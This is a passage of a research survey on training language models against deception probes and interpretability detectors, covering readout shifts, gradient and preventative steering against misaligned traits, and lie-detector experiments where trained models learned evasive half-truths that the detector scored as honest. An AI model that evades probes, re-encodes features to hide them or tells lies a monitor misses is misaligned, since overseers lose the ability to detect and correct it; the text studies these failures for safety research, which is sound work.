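The ELK problem can also affect a probe before anyone trains against it. If people labelled the examples, the probe may have learned to detect what a person would call deceptive. A model could then lower the probe's score by telling lies that people believe, without changing how it represents anything.

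### The case for each change

People usually argue that a readout shift is easier because a linear probe's score depends on one direction out of thousands, while cheating may depend on many circuits. For example, a model that hard-codes answers has to notice which inputs the tests use, work out the expected outputs and write code that returns them.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because although removing every circuit that contributes to cheating would take a lot of change, preventing the cheat may only require changing one step. Similarly, GPT2-medium became less toxic without losing its toxic capabilities. If the model already writes honest programs some of the time, making it do so more often could also be a small change.

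There is also reason to think that readout shifts are hard to learn. To go on cheating, the model has to keep whatever information the cheat requires. For example, it may need to track which answers are hard-coded so that the rest of the program fits them. It has to encode this information differently at every layer and token that the probe reads, and any later computation that used the old encoding has to adapt. Evading a single probe at one layer takes little of this change, and the amount grows when probes read many layers.

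How much easier one change is than the other depends on the feature. In July 2026, a participant in the debate about training on interpretability tools argued that the practice is more dangerous the more the model can disguise the relevant features without sabotaging its own thinking, and the more strongly training favours having those features. A linear probe would be a poor defence against a model avoiding shutdown, because the probe is easy to evade and the pressure to avoid shutdown is strong, since staying on helps with nearly any goal. A method that captured the deep structure of the model's thinking, and was used early in training to steer the model away from an inessential bad habit, would probably hold up. Developers should therefore be able to explain why the features they rely on are more robust to optimisation than the misbehaviour they want to remove, though the participant expected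 that almost none could.

This is a better test than a general ban, but it is hard to apply in advance. Ablation shows whether a model currently uses a feature, as LLaMA 7B does with parts of speech. But a model that re-encodes a feature keeps the information, so the damage from ablation may greatly overstate the damage from moving that information to another direction.

### Three costs

The arguments on both sides are about how much task reward a change loses, how far it moves the weights, and how much it damages other computations that use the same feature.

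| Cost | Readout shift | Stopping the cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward lost | None, if the cheat still works | The difference between what cheating and honest work earn |
| Distance in the weights | Short for one probe, longer for probes at many layers | Short if the model often works honestly already, long if it must learn how |
| Damage elsewhere | Grows with the number of later computations that use the feature | Small, unless the same circuits serve other tasks |

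A toy calculation shows how the costs interact. Suppose training has to lower a probe's logit by 6. Let a be the distance that the weights move towards a readout shift, and b the distance they move towards honest work. As before, each unit of a lowers the logit by 2 and each unit of b lowers it by 1, so 2a + b = 6. Training favours the mixture with the lowest total cost,

C = (μ/2)(a² + b²) + t·b + (k/2)·a²,

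where neither a nor b can be negative. Here μ is the price of moving the weights, t is the task reward lost per unit of honest work, and k measures the damage done by altering a feature that other computations use. When the cheapest mixture contains both changes, they cost the same per unit of logit at the margin, which gives

(μ + k)·a/2 = μ·b + t.

With μ = 1, the share of the fall that comes from changed behaviour is as follows.

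| Task reward lost by working honestly (t) | Feature used only by the probe (k = 0) | Feature used widely (k = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (honest work pays more) | 47% | 87% |
| 0 (both pay the same) | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 73% |
| 10 | 0% | 47% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% |

If only the probe uses the feature, a reward of 1.5 for cheating is enough to make the entire fall in the probe's score a readout shift. The reward has to be 16 times larger, at 24, to do this when the feature is widely used. Repairing the task reward helps in both cases.

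The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured all three quantities in a real model. The calculation also assumes that the penalty is strong enough to force the full fall. If the penalty is too small to make either change worthwhile, the model will go on cheating and being flagged.

### When the task pays for the bad behaviour

The hardest case for a developer is when the training data reward the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. Goodfire gives the example of a model learning from maths solutions written in pirate speech. A developer who wants the model to learn only the maths might remove the directions that represent pirate speech from each gradient. Goodfire says this eventually fails because the data still reward talking like a pirate, so the model finds another way to express it. It calls the alternative "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes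 gradients, but its essay gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Goodfire, measured a nastier trait in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that recommend gaslighting and isolating people. They then asked it new questions and had a language model grade its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. They defined the trait's direction as the difference between the class means for evil and harmless answers. During training, which lasted one pass through the data, they altered the part of the gradient along this direction at every layer.

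| Treatment of the gradient along the trait direction | "Evil" score after training on evil data |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 |

Removing the part of the training push that lay along the trait direction made almost no difference. At the layer where the researchers measured it, the average cosine between the push and the trait direction was only about 0.012. Nearly all of the push therefore lay in other directions, and that was enough to teach the trait.

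Forcing the gradient to weaken the trait almost completely prevented the model from learning it, even though every training example rewarded it. This resembles a penalty that pushes activations along −w, and here the push changed the behaviour. The frozen probe in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments pushed in much the same way, but the models still gave harmful help. The results may differ because Grant and colleagues used a direction that produces the trait when added to the activations, and because they applied the push at every layer rather than through a single fitted probe.

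The success may not last, though. When the researchers forced the gradient's sign for more than one epoch, the activations moved far along the trait direction and the model's answers became incoherent. The experiment is good evidence that pushing along a causal direction can change behaviour early in training, but we can't infer from it where long training would end up.

### When a good alternative pays as well

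Neel Nanda expects training on internals to work best when the data permit a good solution as well as a bad one. He argued in 2026 that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If the model can do well only by breaking the developer's intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If a harmless solution also does well, the intervention only has to be "more robust than that alternative is dispreferred", which he called a much lower bar. In the toy calculation, this is the difference between a t of 24 and a t near zero.

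The standard test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. A model can fit the fine-tuning data either by learning only the narrow habit or by becoming a worse-behaved assistant overall.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to block the broader solution. They identify directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept and delete them throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. After training, the deletion stops and the model runs normally. The researchers reported about a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers, with no loss of performance on the training task. Nanda, one of the researchers, was later more cautious, saying the approach "seems to somewhat work".

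*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a case study, supports the basic idea. It reports that keeping fine-tuning orthogonal to a single direction, derived from the model's behaviour, reduced misalignment, and that the effect was specific to one persona. The study covers one family of models, and some results come from a single run, so it provides little evidence about how general the method is.

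Deleting a direction thus seems to work against emergent misalignment, but removing the gradient along a direction did nothing to stop the "evil" trait. The two experiments used different methods and different data. A model can fit the insecure code examples in a harmless way, whereas every answer in the evil dataset shows the trait itself. Nanda's argument predicts this pattern, although a fair test would apply one method to both datasets.

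### Supplying the trait during training

In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift along that direction to fit the data.

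During training, the activation h at one layer becomes h + εv, where v is the trait direction and ε sets the strength. Grant and colleagues tested this on the evil dataset with ε = 2, at layer 20, over three epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an "evil" score of 91.7, and preventative steering reduced it to 33.3. On a milder version of the data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length barely lowered the score.

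The textbook's explanation covers only part of this. If the vector only supplied the trait so that the model didn't have to learn it, the training examples should become easier to predict. They did at low strengths, and the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75. But at ε = 2 the loss was higher than with no vector, and protection kept improving up to ε = 9, where the score was 2.8. At these strengths the vector supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, so training pushes the model's activations away from the trait. After training at ε = 2, with the vector removed, the model's activations were further from the trait than the original model's.

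This would also explain why the method can reduce a trait that a model already has. When the researchers started from a model with a strong evil persona and continued training it on evil data, the score was 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it. The judge grades only the answers and uses no detector, so the lower score reflects a change in behaviour, at least on the questions asked.

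Preventative steering isn't very selective. In one version of the data, every evil answer was also in capital letters, a harmless habit the model was meant to learn. The model used capitals 99.4% of the time when trained without protection, but only 50.8% with preventative steering at ε = 2. Stronger settings blocked the evil answers almost completely but also blocked the capitals. The method also reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

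*Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests a case with a clearer alternative. The experimenters taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training, each phrased in 20 ways. A new fact resembles a hallucination because the model's earlier training supports neither. The model can learn the particular facts, or it can become more likely to hallucinate in general.

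| Method | New facts answered correctly | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | Raised |
| Steering away from hallucination after training | 37% | At the original level |
| Preventative steering | 79% | At the original level |

Preventative steering prevented the broader change and kept most of the facts, with a loss of 14 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, held steady. This is a much better tradeoff than with the capital letters, probably because the new facts depend less on the direction that the developer is controlling.

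A developer who tests a model only on ordinary prompts may wrongly conclude that its misalignment is cured. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies three other remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. After these remedies, the models often showed no misalignment on standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain contextual cues. The training had left them with a narrower rule about when to misbehave, which may also be easy for a network to learn.

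### What longer training does to the comparison

More training reduces only one of the three penalties, the one on how far the weights move. A model that cheats less loses task reward at every step as long as cheating earns more reward, and damage to a shared feature keeps raising the loss until something repairs it. A larger change in the weights, however, only takes more steps. In the toy calculation, μ is roughly 1 divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps, so ten times as many steps cut the penalty for a given distance to about a tenth.

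Suppose another readout shift uses an obscure direction. It loses no task reward and damages nothing, but each unit of movement lowers the logit by only 0.1. With t = 2 and a widely used feature, in a short run with μ = 1, this shift accounts for about 1% of the fall in the logit and changed behaviour accounts for 72%. With a hundred times as much training, changed behaviour accounts for 57%. With a thousand times as much, it accounts for none of the fall, so the cheating would come back under the same penalty.

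Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw something similar in a real model (*BLOCK-EM*, 2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance, and wanted to stop this from making the model misaligned in general. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of separate features. They looked for features that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and made the misaligned model behave better when reversed, and kept 20 of them at layer 20.

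During fine-tuning, they ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same text and penalised any movement of these features beyond the copy's values in the harmful direction. For a feature whose increase goes with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

max(0, z_model − z_original)²,

where z is the feature's activation. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning strengthens the feature, so there is no reward for pushing it ever lower.

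After training on bad financial advice without the penalty, 40% of answers to general test questions were misaligned. The strongest penalty cut this to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. Averaged over six subjects, a moderate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and the intended bad advice by only 4%. Penalising random features had little or no effect. These results came from one epoch of training. They fit the argument that penalising causal features changes behaviour when the task permits a narrower solution.

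With more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. To find out where it came from, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers above the penalty, which might have learned to work around it. The misalignment still returned. They then took a model in which it had returned and replaced the model's layer 20 activations with those of the original model as it wrote each token. The misalignment disappeared, although the later layers still had their trained weights, so the cause must have been present at layer 20 or below.

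When the researchers searched layer 20 again, they found new features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising these together with the original 20 features kept misalignment consistently lower in another long training run. So the first penalty had blocked the features the model would most easily have used to become generally misaligned, and with further training it had learned to use others in the same layer. Unlike what many probes detect, the original features did cause the behaviour, but other features could cause it too.

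## How accurate must a detector be before training removes the behaviour?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features, longer training made the model misaligned again through other features. A detector that misses some kinds of bad behaviour leaves a similar gap. Cundy and Gleave tested how much the size of this gap matters by varying one lie detector's threshold, so that it caught between about a third of lies and nearly all of them. They then measured how often the models trained with it lied.

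### How the detector entered training

The dataset, DolusChat, contains 65,000 pairs of answers written by commercial language models. Each prompt gives the model a role and several facts, at least one of them awkward, and then asks a question that touches on the awkward material. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says the system worked normally. The facts in the prompt determine which answer is true, so nobody has to guess what the model believes.

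Cundy and Gleave reserved 5% of the examples for the detector and 5% for testing the finished models, and used the other 58,500 for training. The detector, a mid-layer probe, reads the activations of the original model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the detector's threshold on 325 of the examples reserved for it.

Simulated raters then compared the two answers to each prompt, using the rewards given earlier: 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. The probability that they prefer the truth is

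P(truth preferred) = e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie)).

This formula gives a missed lie a 73% chance of beating the truth and a caught lie a 12% chance. The paper's text says 5% for the caught lie, which must be a mistake. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from FAR.AI, the non-profit where both researchers work, says that raters prefer the truth to a caught lie 88% of the time, which matches the formula. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, also agrees with the formula. A 5% chance would fit a reward difference of 3, which is the difference between a missed lie and a caught one.

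Cundy and Gleave first gave the model one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The resulting model was both the starting point for training with DPO or GRPO and the reference model for the KL penalty, whose coefficient β was 0.1 unless stated otherwise. DPO is off-policy, meaning the model learns from labelled pairs that it did not write. With GRPO, which is on-policy, it learns from its own answers, scored by a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

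The detector affected training only through the labels. It never scored an answer that the model wrote during training, and no gradient passed through it. To evaluate a finished model, the researchers had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was deceptive, and they ran the detector on the original model's activations as that model read the answer. A shift in the trained model's own activations therefore could not raise its reward or lower its detector score, so a lie could evade the detector only through its wording.

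### Where the models stopped lying

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lied in about 22% of its answers. After GRPO, it lied in more than 85% of its answers if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and in less than 25% if the detector caught more than 80%. With DPO, the rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic detector settings.

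Cundy and Gleave looked more closely at three models, using 100 prompts.

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used for labelling (TPR) | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Exactly where the switch happens under GRPO is uncertain. The paper gives about 0.7 in one place and about 0.75 in another, and in an appendix, models begin to turn honest above about 0.6. Hollinsworth and colleagues, who controlled the KL divergence differently and trained the reward model for less time, found a shallower curve. A developer shouldn't read much into the difference between a detector that catches 72% of lies and one that catches 78%.

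The rates of lying are also approximate. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers, so it can't measure a rate of 8% very precisely. It may have missed some subtler lies. When Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the judge stricter instructions, the measured rate for a model trained at a TPR of 0.7 rose from 57.5% to 74%, and a human annotator agreed with the stricter version in 28 of 33 disputed cases.

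Even so, the difference between 93% and 8% is far too large to be measurement error. The same training method, with the same incentive to tell undetected lies, produced a model that usually lied in one case and a mostly honest model in the other.

### What if the detector missed lies at random?

Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies and misses the rest purely by chance. A lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 with probability 1 − t, so on average it earns

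2 − 3t.

The truth earns 1. Lying therefore pays only if 2 − 3t > 1, which means that t is below one third.

The labels in this experiment record only which answer won, so another way to find the break-even point is to ask when the lie wins most comparisons. That requires

0.73·(1 − t) + 0.12·t > 0.5,

or t below about 0.38. (With the paper's figure of 5%, it would be 0.34, so the slip hardly matters here.) By either calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should be good enough.

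The models kept lying at much higher TPRs. At a TPR of 57%, a lie earned 0.29 on average, compared with 1 for the truth, and the raters preferred the lie in only 38% of pairs. Yet the model trained on their preferences lied in 93% of its answers. Random misses alone would explain a switch to honesty at a TPR of 70% only if a missed lie were worth about 5.7 to the raters, rather than 2.

The most likely explanation is that the trained model learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector tends to miss.

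Cundy and Gleave's samples support this. In one test prompt, an AI runs a virtual museum and knows that one exhibit presents a fabricated environmental record for a company. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the record. The researchers ran the detector on several possible answers.

| Answer | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Truthful answer from the dataset | 0.00000002 |
| Deceptive answer from the dataset | 0.99999 |
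| The same lie as a short poem | 0.9999993 |
| The same lie in Russian | 0.9998 |
| A lie written by hand with words common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately" | 0.07 |
| Trained model: nobody has verified the claims "yet", but they reflect the company's public goals | 0.000002 |
| Trained model: the goals belong to "verified corporate strategies", so no verification is required | 0.0006 |
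| Trained model: the exhibit rests on verified data | 0.12 |

The last three answers come from a model trained with GRPO and a detector that caught about 68% of lies. The detector still worked well when the language or style changed, which suggests that it had learned something real about lying. It did much worse on half-truths and evasive answers. The example is a single prompt that the researchers chose to examine by hand, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't show how common it is.

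### Which errors can a model learn to use?

A probe's errors always have a cause, but they act like random errors as long as the reward model can't predict which lies the probe will miss. They become systematic if the reward model gets better at predicting this.

Suppose that five out of seven lies in the dataset are blatant and the rest are evasive, and that the reward model can distinguish the two kinds but has no other information about which lies the detector misses.

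| | Caught at a strict threshold | Average reward | Caught at a lenient threshold | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant lies | 90% | −0.70 | 97% | −0.91 |
| Evasive lies | 20% | 1.40 | 73% | −0.19 |
| All lies | 70% | −0.10 | 90% | −0.70 |

At the strict threshold, the detector catches 70% of lies and the average lie earns far less than the truth. But an evasive lie earns 1.40, so a model that can write evasive lies gets the most reward by always writing them. At the lenient threshold, neither kind of lie earns more than the truth. Whether training favours honesty therefore depends on the TPR for the kind of lie the detector catches least often, among the kinds the reward model can recognise, rather than on the overall TPR. For these rewards, that TPR has to be above a third.

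A reward model that can make finer distinctions will find smaller groups of lies that the detector nearly always misses. The TPR determines how hard they are to find. Let q be the probability, in the reward model's estimate, that the detector misses a particular lie. Its expected reward is 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, which beats the truth if q is above two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. Without any information about the wording, the odds are (1 − t) to t. By Bayes' rule, the wording must therefore be more than

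2t / (1 − t)

times as common among missed lies as among caught ones.

| TPR | Missed lies among the 58,500 training examples | How many times as common the wording must be among missed lies |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 39,000 | 1 |
| 57% | 25,200 | 2.7 |
| 68% | 18,700 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 11,700 | 8 |
| 91% | 5,300 | 20 |
| 95% | 2,900 | 38 |
| 99% | 600 | 198 |

At a TPR of one third, lying breaks even when misses are random, so no clue is necessary. At 57%, a modest clue is enough. At 95%, the reward model needs a very strong clue and has only about 2,900 examples to learn it from. Lying would still earn more reward than honesty if the model could pick out the lies the detector misses, but the labels contain much less evidence about which lies those are.

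If this is right, training with a reward model that learns more from the same examples should require a better detector to produce an honest model. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a stronger reward model that was given the value of every answer (2, 1 or −1) instead of having to infer it from which answer won each comparison. Models trained with it became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same appendix.

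The stronger reward model gave roughly the right reward to about 70% of missed lies when the detector's TPR was 60%, 55% at a TPR of 70%, 35% at 88%, and almost none near 100%. It recognised the truth almost perfectly at every TPR. So a more accurate detector made the reward model worse at predicting which lies the detector would miss, but not at telling lies from truth.

Any safe TPR therefore depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many examples, a detector that catches 95% of lies would miss about 29,000 of them, more than the detector that caught only 57% missed here. Cundy and Gleave did not vary the size of the training set, so their results don't show how much this would change the TPR at which the switch happens. But there is little reason to think other developers can rely on 75% or 80%. Cundy and Gleave expect the figure to depend on the dataset, and they worry that larger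 models will learn to evade a detector from fewer examples.

### Why were the honest models honest?

The honest models did not maximise the reward that the labels offered. At β = 0.1, the odds of a missed lie against the truth increase by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, under the earlier formula for the best model with a KL penalty. The following figures assume that the model initially lies 22% of the time, the detector catches the usual share of those lies, and the reward model reproduces the values of 2, 1 and −1.

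| TPR | Optimal rate of lying if nobody can tell which lies the detector will miss | Optimal rate if the model can tell | Observed with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.02% | 99.96% | 93% |
| 95% | 0.00% | 99.7% | 8% |

The factor of 22,000 is so large that the starting rate hardly matters. At a true positive rate (TPR) of 57%, the trained model behaved much as though it could tell which lies the detector would miss, but at 95% it behaved much as though it could not. The penalty at β = 0.1 was far too weak to explain on its own why the model was honest at 95%.

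Cundy and Gleave reach a similar conclusion by varying the penalty strength β. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, models trained at β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time. At β = 0.001, every answer followed the same template, which began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and continued with a few words from the prompt. Cundy and Gleave report that lying falls towards zero as β increases, while FAR.AI's summary gives 25% at β = 0.5, the highest value it mentions. The formula for the optimum gives about 40% at that value if the model knows exactly which lies the detector will miss, so the penalty reduced lying at least as much as predicted.

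With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the strength of the penalty, β, made much less difference. If only a strong penalty had kept the model from telling profitable lies, weakening it should have brought the lies back. It mostly didn't, which is good evidence that the reward model had not learned which lies were profitable. The model's answers are mostly true, but this depends on what the reward model had not learned. More data or a better reward model could make the model less honest without any change in the detector.

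The formula also suggests how a modest improvement in the reward model could cause a large jump in lying, which Cundy and Gleave doubted. As the TPR fell from 88% to 70%, the stronger reward model's recognition of missed lies rose only from 35% to 55%, yet lying rose from about 25% to about 90%. That rise multiplies the odds of lying by 27. At β = 0.1, the optimal model does this when the reward for lying rises by 0.1 × ln 27, or about 0.33, which is small given that a missed lie earns 3 more than a caught one. A small change in the reward model can therefore flip the behaviour if lying already earned almost as much reward as honesty. This is only a possible explanation, because training may not have reached the optimum.

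A developer who relies on the KL penalty has to accept that it limits useful changes as well as lies. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models have been using ever smaller values of β.

### Does it help if the model can't experiment?

According to FAR.AI's summary, DPO models trained on the same labelled pairs as GRPO models lied half as often on average, and never more than 65% of the time, even with the worst detectors. Changing β did not significantly affect how often they lied. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, they lied less than 10% of the time even when β was extremely low.

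Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. In GRPO, the model generates eight answers to the same question, and training compares their scores. If one of the eight is an evasive half-truth and the reward model scores it highly, training makes such half-truths more common, and the next batch contains more of them to compare. DPO trains the model on one true and one false answer per question, neither of which it wrote. It is hard to tell from a single pair whether a lie was preferred because of its wording or because of something about the question.

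A DPO model can easily learn how often raters prefer lies. If it lied at that same rate, its lying would fall linearly with the detector's TPR, from 73% with a useless detector to 12% with a perfect one. At a TPR of 82%, the line gives 23%, and the DPO model in the table lied 15% of the time. With GRPO, the model lied more often than raters preferred lies at a TPR of 57% (93% against 38%) and less often at a TPR of 95% (8% against 15%).

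So exploration amplifies whichever answer the reward model scores higher, which helps when that answer is true. But the comparison does not isolate exploration, because GRPO also uses a separate reward model and the methods may differ in how far they move the model from its starting point. Training a DPO model on fresh pairs of its own answers would be a cleaner test.

Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy methods for developers who use a detector this way. The advice is reasonable, but on-policy methods generally produce better models. This experiment doesn't show that difference because DolusChat has no measure of quality apart from honesty, but a developer training a model to solve hard problems would notice it.

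### Lies that pass the threshold but still look suspicious

In the museum example, the trained model's most direct lie scored 0.12, more than six million times the score of the truthful answer. The detector still didn't flag it, because the threshold for catching 68% of lies is above 0.999.

The same pattern appeared across the 100 prompts. Nearly all the answers from the GRPO model trained at a TPR of 57% scored below the training threshold, but many scored much higher than the true answers in the dataset. A developer could therefore have caught many of these lies by lowering the same probe's threshold, though this would also have raised more false alarms. Answers from the GRPO model trained at a TPR of 95% scored very similarly to honest answers, as one would expect if most of them were honest.

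The lies stopped where they did because a label records only which side of the threshold an answer falls on. A lie that scores 0.12 gets the same label as one that scores 0.0000001, so training doesn't reward the model for lowering the score any further. A penalty proportional to the score would, at least in principle, keep pushing it down. A developer who trains on yes-or-no labels at a strict threshold may therefore keep some ability to detect lies with the same probe by using a lower threshold, but only while that lower threshold stays out of training. If the developer used it to label the next round, the model could learn to score below it too.

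This check works less well for the DPO model. Its answers also scored higher than the honest answers in the dataset, but 85% of the model's answers were true, so a lower threshold would mostly flag true statements.

These scores can't show whether training changed the model's activations, because they come from the original model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues later refitted the probe on the trained models' activations and found about the same rates of undetected lies, which fits the view that the models evaded the detector through what they wrote. In terms of the four outcomes described at the start, the wording changed, and so did the behaviour. The model lied in 22% of answers before training and 93% afterwards. Raters preferred undetected lies, so training rewarded the model for lying more, and the detector influenced which lies it told.

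### False alarms and random checks

A detector that flags every answer has a true positive rate (TPR) of 100%. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, such a detector would still produce accurate labels, because expensive raters check each flagged answer and would recognise the true ones. The only drawback would be the time the raters spend checking. The detector used in the experiment had to flag more than 10% of honest answers to catch over 99% of lies.

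Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version without the expensive raters, in which every flagged answer gets −1, whether true or false. The truth then earns 1 − 2·FPR on average, and with random errors lying pays if

TPR < (1 + 2·FPR) / 3.

With no false alarms, the accuracy the detector needs is again one third. A false positive rate of 25% raises it to one half. In preliminary runs, the cheaper version gave much the same results as the standard one up to a true positive rate of about 90%. Above that, lying increased again as false alarms became common. The evidence for this increase is weak, because it comes largely from one model that lied much more than the others, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did not reproduce it.

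Expensive raters could also check answers at random, without any detector. Their misses would be random, because the wording of a lie wouldn't affect whether it was checked. Checking a share c of all answers catches a share c of lies, so lying no longer raises the model's expected reward once c exceeds one third. A detector has to catch much more than a third of lies to be safe, because the model can learn which lies it misses.

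Cundy and Gleave compare estimated costs, assuming 120,000 answers and a detector that catches 80% of lies. The last column applies their formula. The paper's own figures are somewhat lower but lead to the same conclusions.

| Share of answers that are lies | Examples of lies used to fit the detector | Expensive labels needed | Average reward for lying if raters spend the same labels on random checks |
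|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 | 1.55 |

With the detector, a lie gets an average reward of −0.4 in all three cases, as long as the model doesn't learn to evade the detector. When half the answers are lies, as in DolusChat, random checks with the same budget also give honesty a higher reward than lying, and the model can't evade them. The detector has a clear advantage only when lies are rarer and the developer fits it on few examples. This case is more realistic, since deployed models presumably don't lie in half of their answers.

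Cundy and Gleave recommend that detectors used for labelling have a true positive rate above 90% on the kind of text the developer will label, and that developers also keep a separate monitor that is not used in training. The kind of text matters as much as the 90% threshold, because a detector fitted on different data can produce far more false alarms, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found.

A developer could also combine a detector with random checks. Suppose expensive raters check every flagged answer and a random share c of the rest. A lie that the detector always misses then earns 2 − 3c on average, so it is no longer worthwhile if c is above one third. With numerical rewards, a harsher penalty would reduce the number of checks needed. If a caught lie earned −8, checking 10% of the unflagged answers would be enough. Preference labels can't express a harsher penalty, because they record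 only which answer won. Even if raters rejected every lie they caught, unchecked lies would still win 73% of their comparisons. Raters would have to check about 32% of the unflagged answers before the lies that the detector misses lost more often than they won.

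## Does a larger model hide better, or is it easier to read?

Cundy and Gleave found the detection rates that kept their models honest mainly in experiments on one Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Companies train far larger models, and size could change the result in either direction. A larger model has more room to store information in places a probe doesn't measure, and it may need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses. But larger models tend to represent concepts more distinctly, which makes a probe more accurate at the start of training.

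### What superposition does to a probe

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any one text involves only some of the concepts. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, which means that a probe for one concept also picks up a little of every other active concept whose direction isn't exactly perpendicular.

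Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. Suppose a text activates 1,000 other concepts, each as strongly as deception and each in a random direction. Their combined interference then has a standard deviation of √(1000/d) times the strength of the deception signal.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Standard deviation of the interference | 0.70 | 0.25 |
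| AUROC of a probe along the deception direction | 0.84 | 0.998 |

Real concepts don't point in random directions, and a larger model probably represents more of them, so the true gain is likely smaller. Still, this is a simple reason to expect probes to improve with size.

The extra dimensions also give a larger model more places to put information that the probe can't detect. But even a small model needs very little room to evade one frozen probe, so the extra room matters more when a developer reads many layers or keeps refitting the probe.

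How models represent deception is less clear. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, fitted probes to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, after reducing the activations to the few directions in which they vary most. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one such direction and at least 0.977 with ten. These results show only that the direction that identifies deception is not the one along which activations vary most. Kumar's conclusion that deception does not lie along a single direction goes too far, because a linear probe on ten directions still combines them into one.

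Kumar's transfer tests are better evidence. When a probe fitted on lies told in role-play was tested on statements that contradict the model's own beliefs, its AUROC was 0.85 in the 4B model, 0.43 in the 12B model and 0.22 in the 27B model. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. If larger models represent different kinds of deception more separately, a probe for one kind won't detect the others.

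### Which part is larger?

"Capacity" can refer to the model, the part of it that training can change, the reward model or the probe, and its effect differs among them.

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The correction's rank, roughly the number of independent directions it can affect, is at most r. The simplest readout shift, adding a constant vector along −w, needs only a rank of 1 if some combination of the layer's inputs is nearly constant across texts. A change in behaviour may also need only a low rank, so the rank by itself doesn't favour either result.

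A larger reward model is more clearly dangerous when the detector supplies the labels, because it may need fewer examples of lies that the detector missed to learn what those lies have in common.

Probe capacity is the factor that most favours the developer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) distinguishes a probe's number of parameters from its input span (how many layers and tokens it reads). A small neural network on one token has more parameters than a linear probe but the same span, while a transformer that reads all layers and tokens has more parameters and a wider span. More parameters help only if the activations contain nonlinear information that the linear probe misses. On Kumar's standard test data, a small neural network scored about the same as a linear probe at every model size, so the extra parameters added almost nothing. A wider span can still help because it makes a readout shift harder.

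### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the largest test of scale so far, repeating the lie-detector experiment on five Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. They again used DolusChat's pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, and their detector was a linear probe on the middle layer. The reward model and the policy both started from the same model as the probe, so all three increased in size together.

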